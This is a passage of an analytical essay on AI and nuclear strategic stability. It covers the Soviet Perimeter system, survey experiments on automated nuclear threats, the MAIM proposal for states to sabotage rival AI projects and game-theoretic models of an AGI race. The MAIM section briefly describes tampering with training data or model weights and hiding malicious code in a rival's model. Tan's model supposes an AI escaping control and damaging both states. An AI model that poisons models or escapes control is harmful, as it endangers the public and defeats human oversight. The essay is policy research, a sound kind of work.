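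North Korea is evidence against this prediction. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output, according to Winter-Levy, yet they have had little success in forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. Fearon says nuclear weapons have changed conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A poor country can accept a lot of risk when its survival is at stake. Russia might become weak in every respect except its nuclear weapons and still be able to deter an invasion. The Soviet collapse shows that nuclear weapons cannot hold a country together, but Soviet leaders did not use theirs to try to save the country.

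Small arsenals look easiest to destroy because an attacker has fewer chances to fail. If there are only ten targets, a 99 percent chance of destroying each one gives about a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and usually has one on patrol, so an enemy that could reliably follow that submarine would have solved most of the problem of disarming Britain. But the enemy would also have to account for American forces, because Britain is allied with the United States. Similarly, if China attacked the United States, it would have to allow for British and French weapons.

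North Korea has no comparable protection, since its ally China might not fight a nuclear war for it. A disarming strike against North Korea is therefore much more feasible than one against China or Russia. Even a small failure would probably still lead to the loss of a city, because a missed launcher could destroy Seoul, which is too close to the border for interceptors in Alaska or California to protect.

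### When the fear is false

A government can mistakenly believe that a rival is about to break its deterrent. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in a collection she wrote with colleagues that the greatest danger may come before AGI, during a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would give states a shared understanding of the risks. Faster progress might shorten the uncertain period, but Brundage warns that it would also leave governments less time to check their fears. Openness is the more useful part of Kreps's proposal, but a race gives states a strong reason for secrecy.

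A state's false belief that a rival could disarm it can cause harm even without leading to a preventive attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states that fear for their weapons to move towards hair-trigger alert and to act on increasingly ambiguous signs of attack. Suppose that a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years. If officers launch in response to 1 percent of such alarms, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over the decade is 1 percent. If fear of a disarming strike raises that launch rate to 10 percent, the chance of war also rises to 10 percent, even if the rival never had the ability to disarm the state.

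Doubts about command systems could have a similar effect. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* warns that leaders who lack confidence in their networks may "lash out" in a crisis instead of deliberating. Fearon sees one modest benefit in such doubts. If every government suspects that enemies have penetrated its military systems, all of them may hesitate to start a complicated operation. A deliberate first strike is complicated, but launching on a false warning can be fairly simple, so these doubts may do less to prevent it.

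The attacker's leaders might also believe they had found every launcher when their AI system had mistaken decoys for real ones, and they could not discover the error until they attacked. Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a first strike on such evidence without the pressure of a crisis. He worries more about a severe crisis, in which even a slight improvement in first-strike weapons could increase the mutual fear of surprise attack that Schelling described. Geist similarly argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could have a huge effect on strategic stability even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable.

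Horowitz (2026) suggests that confidence in their ability to retaliate makes governments more careful with AI. He finds that, so far, nuclear states with this confidence appear less likely than those with less of it to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation. Winter-Levy adds that frightened states might drive their missile trucks faster or communicate less with their forces, which would make an accident more likely.

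## The Soviet Perimeter system and automated retaliation

Instead of attacking first, a state that fears a disarming strike can plan to launch on warning, let officers fire if its leaders are dead, or automate part of the decision to launch. The Soviet Union worked on all three during the Cold War. The best-known of these efforts was Perimeter, a command system also known as Dead Hand.

### The fear of decapitation

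Very few people could order a Soviet nuclear attack, which protected the country against rogue officers but left it open to a decapitation strike. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig on Russia's arsenal, an attack that killed the top leaders and destroyed the central command post could have prevented retaliation.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began a large programme to make launch on warning possible. The command system would not pass on a launch order unless the warning network had reported an attack. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to tell officers to generate the report by hand, so the supreme commander could not start a nuclear war alone.

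Launch on warning would fail if Soviet leaders died or hesitated in the few minutes they had to decide. This danger seemed greater in the early 1980s, when the United States was preparing to put fast, accurate missiles in Europe. Soviet leaders also believed that President Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Perimeter entered service in 1985.

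### What had to happen before it acted

Podvig's book describes three conditions for retaliating without a direct order from the supreme commander:

1. He had authorised it in advance, probably early in the conflict.
2. Detectors, including seismic ones, had recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. Equipment in the command system had confirmed that it could no longer reach him.

If all three conditions held, officers at the central command centre or a reserve one could order a launch with their own codes. If the ordinary communication lines were dead, they could send the order through Perimeter, whose rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order and the codes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. People still made the main decision, but no one further down the chain had to agree to it.

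Thompson (2009) gave a slightly different account in the *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, written after long interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. In his account, Perimeter itself checked for signs of a nuclear explosion and then tested its links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and no more signs of attack appeared for a time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down. If the links had failed, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

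The designers originally planned something closer to a doomsday machine. Once someone activated Perimeter, it would have launched its rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The Soviet Union apparently never deployed this version, because officials worried they might be unable to stop it.

These accounts are not fully independent, because the chapter in Podvig's book draws partly on Yarynich's writings. The chapter acknowledges that almost no information about the Russian command system is public.

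Perimeter's present condition is also uncertain. In 2001 Podvig's book described it as a reserve communication channel that only a human order could set off. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert, and Yarynich told Thompson that engineers kept upgrading it. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it was on combat duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump. These accounts suggest that Perimeter still exists but do not show how much of it is automatic.

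### Why its designers thought it made war less likely

Without Perimeter, a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning of attack had to choose between launching, which might start a war by mistake, and waiting, which might mean dying before he could give the order. With Perimeter, he could activate the system and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and he could switch the system off, but officers could still retaliate after his death if the attack was real.

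Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's sources, said Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Zheleznyakov told Thompson it was there "to cool down all these hotheads". This is a plausible account of what the system could do, but both men were describing it long afterwards, and no Soviet leader is known to have activated it in a crisis and waited.

Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders while remaining secret, but it could deter an American attack only if the Americans knew about it. An American planner in 1985 who thought killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation had no reason to change his mind. Yarynich later called the secrecy "utter stupidity" for this reason, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Soviet officials had feared that the United States would find a way to disable the system if it learned that Perimeter existed.

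### How it could have gone wrong

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the number was suspiciously small, and the early-warning radars had not detected any missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction. War on the Rocks uses the case to show what human judgement can add to an automatic warning.

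A false report of this kind could not have set off Perimeter, which required nuclear explosions. But a single explosion in Moscow could have met two of the conditions by shaking the detectors and cutting the link to the leadership. Officers in a sealed bunker might have been unable to tell an accident or an attack by a third country from an American first strike. In a crisis, the leader might already have met the remaining condition by authorising retaliation.

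Retaliation would then have depended on the officers. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone in the bunker, and he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." That uncertainty might prevent a mistaken launch, but it also meant that Soviet leaders could not be sure of retaliation after a real attack.

AI-enabled cyberattacks could make one of Perimeter's launch conditions easier to meet. An attacker who cut Russian leaders off from their forces, hoping to prevent retaliation, would also give officers in the bunkers a sign that the leaders were dead.

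### Would frightened states automate more?

Perimeter predates modern AI, but other states could also turn to automation if they fear losing their ability to retaliate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains the link between doubts about retaliation and risky uses of AI by a trade-off in which AI can make nuclear forces faster or let them stay on patrol longer, but may also make them less reliable. A state with secure submarines gains little from the extra speed, while one that expects its leaders to die in the first minutes of a war may accept a higher risk of error.

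Horowitz names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as states that might be tempted to automate retaliation. He thinks autocrats have a further motive because they distrust their own soldiers, who might disobey an order to launch. Automation would reduce the number of people who could refuse.

He expects the danger to be greatest soon after a state adopts the technology, when its officers trust it more than they should. In experiments by Linda Skitka and her colleagues, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had not flagged and followed its advice even when better evidence contradicted it. AI for nuclear warning would also have to learn mainly from simulations, because there have been no large missile attacks to train it on.

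Horowitz takes the opposing case seriously. Armed forces test their weapons and want them to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. If AI detected missiles sooner, leaders would also have more time to think. He suggests that officers might later trust AI too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm.

Horowitz admits that the evidence is limited. One of his examples is a 2016 remark by General Robin Rand, then in charge of American nuclear bombers, who wanted a crew on board the new B-21 because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia, by contrast, has worked on the Poseidon underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. But Russia's arsenal is one of the hardest in the world to destroy, and Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in such weapons to its conventional weakness, so the contrast is weak evidence about the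 role of confidence in the second strike. Perimeter supports his argument better, because the Soviet Union developed it out of fear of a decapitation strike, but Soviet officials rejected the fully automatic version.

### Experiments on automated threats

Perimeter was built to retaliate against an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a state could instead use automation to protect its own aggression. A threat of nuclear war over a small conquest is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but it becomes more believable if a computer would carry it out anyway.

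In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea on two samples of the British public and one of members of parliament (MPs). Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

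In the two public samples, each person read one of these versions. The MPs read both, in random order. The table shows how the automated threat changed their answers.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12 points higher | higher | no significant change |
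| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | lower | no significant change | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | higher | no significant change |

In the first public sample, 20 percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the threat Putin controlled. The second experiment left out the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which probably made the two versions seem more alike.

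The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they were less willing to defy the automated threat but did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The nine-percentage-point difference amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs, so the finding needs repeating with a larger group.

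Making the threat explicit raised the MPs' estimates more than automating it did. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports the MPs' reactions to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after the explicit threat and 39.1 percent when the explicit threat was also automated.

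In the experiments, trusted intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated threat, which made it unusually convincing. A real government would struggle to prove what its software would do, and a rival might suspect that someone had kept an off switch. Answering a survey about an imaginary war is also very different from deciding whether to fight a real one. The results suggest that an aggressor might gain something from an automated threat, but not that the gain would justify the risk of an accidental launch.

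### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in a joint paper of July 2022. In its Nuclear Posture Review that year, the United States also promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. According to Lawfare, Trump has not rescinded the agreement with China, as far as is known.

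Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Their list of governments that have made one also leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so it covers only four of the nine nuclear powers.

Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to be less willing to limit automation. China and Russia do not fit this pattern well, because China has the smaller and more vulnerable arsenal, yet it has promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use and Russia has not.

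The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that informs it. A president might have five minutes to act on an AI system's report of incoming missiles. The president would still make the decision but could do little to check the report. Perimeter, in the form the Soviet Union apparently deployed, might even have complied with such an agreement because officers still had to give the order.

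Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, find that using AI in nuclear operations "is clearly taking a back seat" to other priorities at the US Defense Department for now, although work continues on protecting command networks from cyberattack. The American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that new weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. According to ChinaTalk, Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. American submarines at sea can retaliate long after an attack on Washington, which is a good reason to agree about the United States.

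### How a slow loss of confidence could end in sudden war

A deliberate early strike would start a war that would probably destroy the attacker's own country. Leaders can study such a plan and reject it, as President Truman's administration did in 1950. Launch on warning, delegation and automation are easier to accept because they seem to make the state safer without attacking anyone. But they can start a war that no leader has chosen, so they are the more likely danger when both sides can still retaliate.

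With launch on warning, the danger comes from how leaders interpret an alarm. Suppose a warning network gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and never misses a real attack. In quiet times, leaders put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million, so they should think an alarm has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being real. In a severe crisis, they put the daily chance at one in 100. They should then think the same alarm has a 91 percent chance of being real, even if the rival has no plan to attack.

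Leaders who trust their submarines can wait even then, because they can retaliate later, but those who have spent years losing confidence in their forces may believe they have to launch within minutes. In peacetime they would have dismissed the alarm, so their loss of confidence would have had little visible effect.

Delegation increases the number of people who could launch wrongly. If each of ten commanders has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so during a crisis, the total risk is about 1 percent. With 100 commanders it is nearly 10 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority for some circumstances. No commander ever used it. But the fear of decapitation may lead a government to delegate most widely in a crisis, when its officers are tired, frightened and perhaps out of contact.

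Automation leaves people less time to notice errors. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear exchange could not be undone. If two rivals automated their responses, one side's precaution could trigger the other's before either government understood what had happened.

An attacker's confidence is dangerous too. *Out of the Loop* describes war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics. Some groups had a secret way to disrupt their opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of those groups launched a nuclear attack. Players risk nothing real in a game, but the result suggests that some people would risk a nuclear attack if they thought retaliation might fail. A state that fears such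 an attacker has more reason to automate its retaliation, and the attacker then has more reason to strike before the automation is ready.

Attacks on warning and command systems could start a nuclear war even if the attacker wanted to keep the fighting conventional. Since 1993 Russian doctrine has allowed a nuclear first strike in response to such attacks. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and Russian leaders did not respond with nuclear weapons. They could see that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and that the rest of their warning network still worked. A machine programmed to treat the loss of a radar as the start of a first strike might not have taken either fact into account.

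## The proposal to sabotage rival AI projects, and whether states would attack

Launch on warning, delegation and automation all leave the rival's technology intact. A state could instead try to disable it, as Kennedy's officials once considered doing to China's first nuclear plants. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the major powers would sabotage one another's most ambitious AI projects, and that the expectation of sabotage could keep the peace. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

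### How MAIM is meant to work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether or not it keeps control of the result, so those states will act before the project is finished. The state may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control, and the AI may endanger everyone, including the state that built it, if it doesn't. The danger of lost control gives other states a motive that the five premises leave out. A state that fully trusted its rival's intentions might still attack because it did not trust the rival's engineers to control the AI, and a promise of restraint could not reassure it.

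Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures:

1. Spies find out how far the rival has got and what a saboteur could target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data or the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it.
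4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes things that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already exists, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, each government would have to know that the others were ready to escalate, and would have to recognise each step when it came. States would need better cyberweapons, so that nobody had to resort to bombs, and would build their largest data centres far from cities. They would also have to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and find ways to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, perhaps through inspections.

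MAIM's name invites comparison with mutual assured destruction, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated the proposal as an analogue of it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. But under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack and succeeds if it never has to, whereas under MAIM the saboteur moves first, against a rival that has attacked no one. For this reason, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as "a sort of hyperactive Mutually Assured Destruction", and favours restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

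### Knowing when to attack

One objection to MAIM is that an AI project grows by degrees, whereas a nuclear attack is a single event that both sides would recognise. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews this and other objections along with the replies to them. Delaney and Peter Wildeford had argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. The same month, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence.

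The red line usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Delaney considers even this too gradual to mark a clear boundary. A government could add computing power in steps too small to provoke anyone or look like the start of a bid for dominance. If it increased its computing power by 10 percent each month, it would have nearly ten times as much after two years.

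One reply is that vague threats also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it could do so unpunished. Another reply is that a saboteur could start with small attacks, which would show the rival that it had gone too far and leave time to negotiate.

Small attacks can send that message only if the victim recognises them as attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But an engineer who mistakes sabotage for a software bug has received no warning. To deliver the warning, the attacker would have to admit the sabotage, which would put the victim's leaders under pressure to retaliate.

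A state cannot sabotage a project it does not know about. Delaney expects China to notice a dangerous American project, because American companies probably lack the security to keep Chinese spies out and the transition to superintelligence would probably take months or years. He thinks China could still be caught unawares if a sudden advance in algorithms left too little time. Its government might also know about the project but fail to recognise the danger, because influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

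Even good spies would have trouble measuring a rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state might therefore attack a project that was no threat. Suppose one rival project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency detects 80 percent of the real bids but also raises the alarm over 10 percent of harmless projects. About 70 percent of its alarms would then concern harmless projects, so a government that sabotaged every project its spies warned about would mostly be attacking commercial AI.

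### Whether sabotage would work for long enough

A country that expected attacks could bury its data centres or spread the training of a model over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, that insiders and hackers could still reach it, and that a rival could strike during construction. Delaney adds that AI companies now concentrate their computing power in a few places. Dispersing or protecting it would take time and money, and might let China catch up.

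A project spread across many sites is harder for an attacker to stop than one buried underground. If the project could continue, more slowly, from any 10 of its 20 sites, an attacker would have to disable 11 to stop it. Some of the sites would probably also serve hospitals, banks or the armed forces, so the attack would do more harm and look more like the start of a war.

However, the attacker might not need to stop the project. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or simply claim to have. American commanders might then refuse to trust the model with anything important, in which case it could not give the United States a military advantage.

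Sabotage also has to come early. Damaging a training run delays an AI system, but once the system is finished, its owner can copy the weights to other computers, and destroying a data centre then removes computing power without removing the AI. The threatened state therefore has limited time to sabotage the project, just as it has limited time to rely on its nuclear deterrent, and the time for sabotage may run out first. A government unsure about a project would have to decide before it had the best evidence of what the project could do.

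The value of a delay depends on how far behind the attacker is. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it sets American development back by at least six months. Pimpale estimates that China is only about seven months behind the United States, so one six-month delay could nearly close the gap. Russia is several years behind and would have to attack repeatedly to catch up.

Unlike mutual assured destruction, which depends on each side's weapons surviving an attack, MAIM depends on each side's data centres remaining vulnerable to one. Delaney notes that a government that wants MAIM to work might deliberately stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. This would make its most valuable technology easier for foreign spies to inspect, but also easier for criminals and terrorists to steal. Kosygin objected to a similar vulnerability when McNamara proposed it in 1967.

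### Escalation between nuclear powers

Rivals already tolerate a good deal of hacking, but physical attacks on another great power's civilian AI projects would break present norms. Delaney thinks China might reasonably expect fierce retaliation for an attack on American soil. The possible measures he lists escalate from hacking and hired saboteurs to the assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. Such explosions might set American AI back by years. They would also be a nuclear attack on a country with missile submarines at sea, and an American president would be unlikely to treat them as a limited measure against data centres.

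The intercontinental missiles that China is known to deploy carry nuclear warheads. If China fitted one with a conventional warhead and fired it at a data centre in Texas, American officers would have about half an hour to decide whether its warhead was nuclear, and they could not determine that from their screens.

Supporters of MAIM reply that the ladder gives both sides many chances to stop. Delaney expects American leaders to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China might also agree to slow its AI programme, which would make it easier for the United States to accept a joint slowdown. An American government could present its retreat as concern for safety. But Delaney also thinks this could fail, because American hawks might refuse to back down, or Washington might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence.

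MAIM makes two assumptions about nuclear weapons. China would sabotage American AI because it feared that its nuclear weapons would not protect it from a superintelligent rival, yet it would rely on those same weapons to deter the United States from responding with war. Both assumptions can be true only if the weapons deter the United States now but will stop doing so later. If China's submarines and missile trucks are likely to survive, as Winter-Levy and Fearon expect, China can risk sabotage but has much less need for it.

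Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument, starting with a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will work roughly as its supporters describe.

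Delaney's guesses also imply about a 17 percent chance of a serious attack after which the United States refuses to back down. The chance of an effective Chinese campaign is 70 percent of 60 percent, or 42 percent, and the United States does not back down in two fifths of those cases. Not every such refusal would lead to war, and the inputs are one person's judgement. But anyone who finds the 25 percent encouraging should also take the 17 percent into account.

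### RAND's study of preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether any state would use force over AI. They took rapid technical progress as given and considered the politics. The AI research newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables in their framework: how the balance of power is expected to shift, how well different preventive strategies would work, what drawbacks those strategies would have, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

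Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first country's lead will last. In the later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than one to prevent a monopoly.

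The earlier version made the same comparison about preventive "war", while the later one refers to "attacks". The new wording fits the options better because a state can carry out a preventive cyberattack without starting a war. A low probability of war therefore does not imply a low probability of sabotage.

Applying the four variables to the two leading AI powers helps to explain why a monopolist might be the more likely attacker:

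| Variable | China, with the United States about to reach AGI | The United States, with AGI and China close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | a forecast that Chinese leaders may not believe | the loss of an advantage American leaders can already see |
| Chance that an attack works | the United States has more computing power to disable | China has less, and AGI could help to plan the attack |
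| Cost of an attack | retaliation from a much larger nuclear arsenal | retaliation from a smaller arsenal that could still destroy cities |
| Belief that conflict is inevitable | much higher if the two are already fighting over Taiwan | the same |

*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* also distinguishes a state that sees a rival about to win the race from one that has already won and faces challengers. Past cases offer mixed support for the idea that the second is more dangerous. Israel, the only nuclear-armed state in its region, attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The United States did not use force to preserve its own monopoly, which ended in 1949, or attack China's nuclear plants in 1964. None of the countries Israel attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China can, so the Israeli precedent is weak evidence about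 whether the United States would attack Chinese data centres.

Import AI draws an uncomfortable lesson from the study. People who work on AI policy want leaders to understand how powerful the technology may become, but leaders who believe it are the ones most likely to consider an attack. Rendall and colleagues expect disbelief, however, to make governments underestimate the danger of losing control. Ignorance is also unreliable protection against an attack, because a government that discovers the power of AI suddenly, in the middle of a crisis, will have had no time to think about the consequences of attacking.

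### The "suicide region"

The finance scholar David Tan is more pessimistic about the race itself. Using a two-state model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, he argues that a race to AGI lacks the restraint that fear of retaliation provides in a nuclear standoff. "Preemption" in his title means deploying AGI before the other side does, and neither state in the model can attack the other.

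Each state decides whether to deploy its AGI first. Deployment costs I, the investment. With probability π the AI does what its makers intend, and the first state gains a prize V. With probability 1 − π the AI escapes control and inflicts damage D on both states. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, because a state that holds back suffers as much from its rival's disaster as from its own, so it cancels out when the state compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But going first has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival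 goes first.

With I set at 5 and D at 100, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the AI stays under control (π) | Prize above which a state races | Prize above which deployment is worthwhile in itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 950 |
| 50% | 10 | 110 |
| 90% | about 6 | about 17 |

If the chance of control is 50% and the prize is worth 60, both states race, and the winner expects to lose 25. Raising the damage to 1,000 does not slow them down. It only widens the range of prize values for which both states race even though the winner expects a loss, because the upper threshold rises to 1,010 while the lower one stays at 10.

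The second threshold has the same formula as the prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike, where π was the chance of disarming the enemy. The two situations differ in the payoff for waiting. Tan sets it at about zero in the nuclear standoff, since a state that waits survives, but assumes that in the AGI race the rival will deploy if the state does not.

### Does an AGI race lack the nuclear brake?

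Tan's claim that no second strike exists in an AGI race depends on that assumption. The claim also requires that the losing state be left with almost nothing once its rival has AGI, which is doubtful if the losing state's nuclear weapons still protect it.

Tan's model can account for this because it allows the second state a share S of the prize. The threshold for racing is then I/[(1 − 2S)π]. With I = 5 and an even chance of control (π = 0.5), the threshold rises from 10 when the second state gets nothing to 20 when it gets a quarter and 50 when it gets two fifths. A state that expects its deterrent to survive therefore has less reason to rush. If AI is likely to break the deterrent, S falls towards zero and Tan's result holds again. His argument therefore depends on the second of the five premises, and the algebra cannot show whether that premise is true.

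Oddly, the equations include no penalty for being dominated. The loser misses the prize and may suffer from an accident, but it does not lose its independence. Adding such a penalty would give both states an even stronger motive to race.

The model also leaves out sabotage, which would change its result in two opposite ways. A state that expected its project to be attacked would face a loss that its rival did not share, and such a loss does not cancel out. With an even chance of control and damage of 100, an expected loss of 50 from sabotage would raise the threshold for racing from 10 to 110, so the two states would no longer race for a prize of 60. This is the case for MAIM in Tan's terms. But the suicide region would move rather than disappear, because the prize that makes deployment worthwhile in itself would also rise, from 110 to 210. Tan himself proposes a similar penalty, a private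 liability that falls only on whoever deploys unsafe AGI.

Although the shared danger does not affect a state's choice between racing and waiting, it does give each state a reason to attack. In the same example, a state that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 50. Sabotage with a 60 percent chance of halting the project would reduce that expected loss by 30. If nuclear war would be as bad as an AI disaster, the state could accept up to a 30 percent risk of escalation before attacking became worse than waiting. If the damage from an AI disaster doubled to 200 and the damage from war stayed the same, the state could accept twice that risk.

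Mistrust of the rival's engineers makes this worse. Tan calculates a "saviour premium", a state's extra incentive to go first when it thinks its own AI is safer. The premium equals D multiplied by the difference between the chances of control the state assigns to itself and to its rival. If those chances are 60 percent and 40 percent, the premium is 20, which exceeds the cost of deployment in the example, so the state would race even if there were no prize for winning. Both governments can believe their own AI is safer, and either could use that belief to justify sabotage as a service to humanity.

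### Other models of the race

Two RAND studies also model the contest between the United States and China as a game, with different results. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let each country choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, both countries are likely to accelerate. When the perceived costs exceed the benefits, they may still accelerate, but co-operation becomes more stable.

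A hypothetical example shows how racing and restraint can both be stable. Suppose that building AGI first is worth 100 units and building it second is worth nothing. A country that accelerates beats one that does not, and two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. AGI built in haste does 80 units of damage to each country.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
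|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline pace | 50 | −80 |
| Accelerate | 20 | −30 |

A country's best reply is to match its rival, being careful if the rival is careful and racing if the rival races. Danger can therefore keep two countries from starting a race but do little to slow them once they are racing. Tan makes this distinction himself, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his model assumes that the rival is already speeding up.

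Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage to the choices. In his model, two countries' economies would grow fastest if they co-operated, but in a single round each country does better by sabotaging the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each addition makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because in many games repetition encourages co-operation. Root finds some hope in shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control, which could give both countries a reason to limit the technology's spread.

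These models support MAIM's prediction that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other, but they give less support to its claim that the result will be stable. In Root's single-round model, sabotage leaves both countries worse off than co-operation would. Models of this kind also treat each country as one player, although private companies make many of the decisions about American AI. A Chinese warning to the White House would have no effect if the White House did not control the project.

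### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear powers

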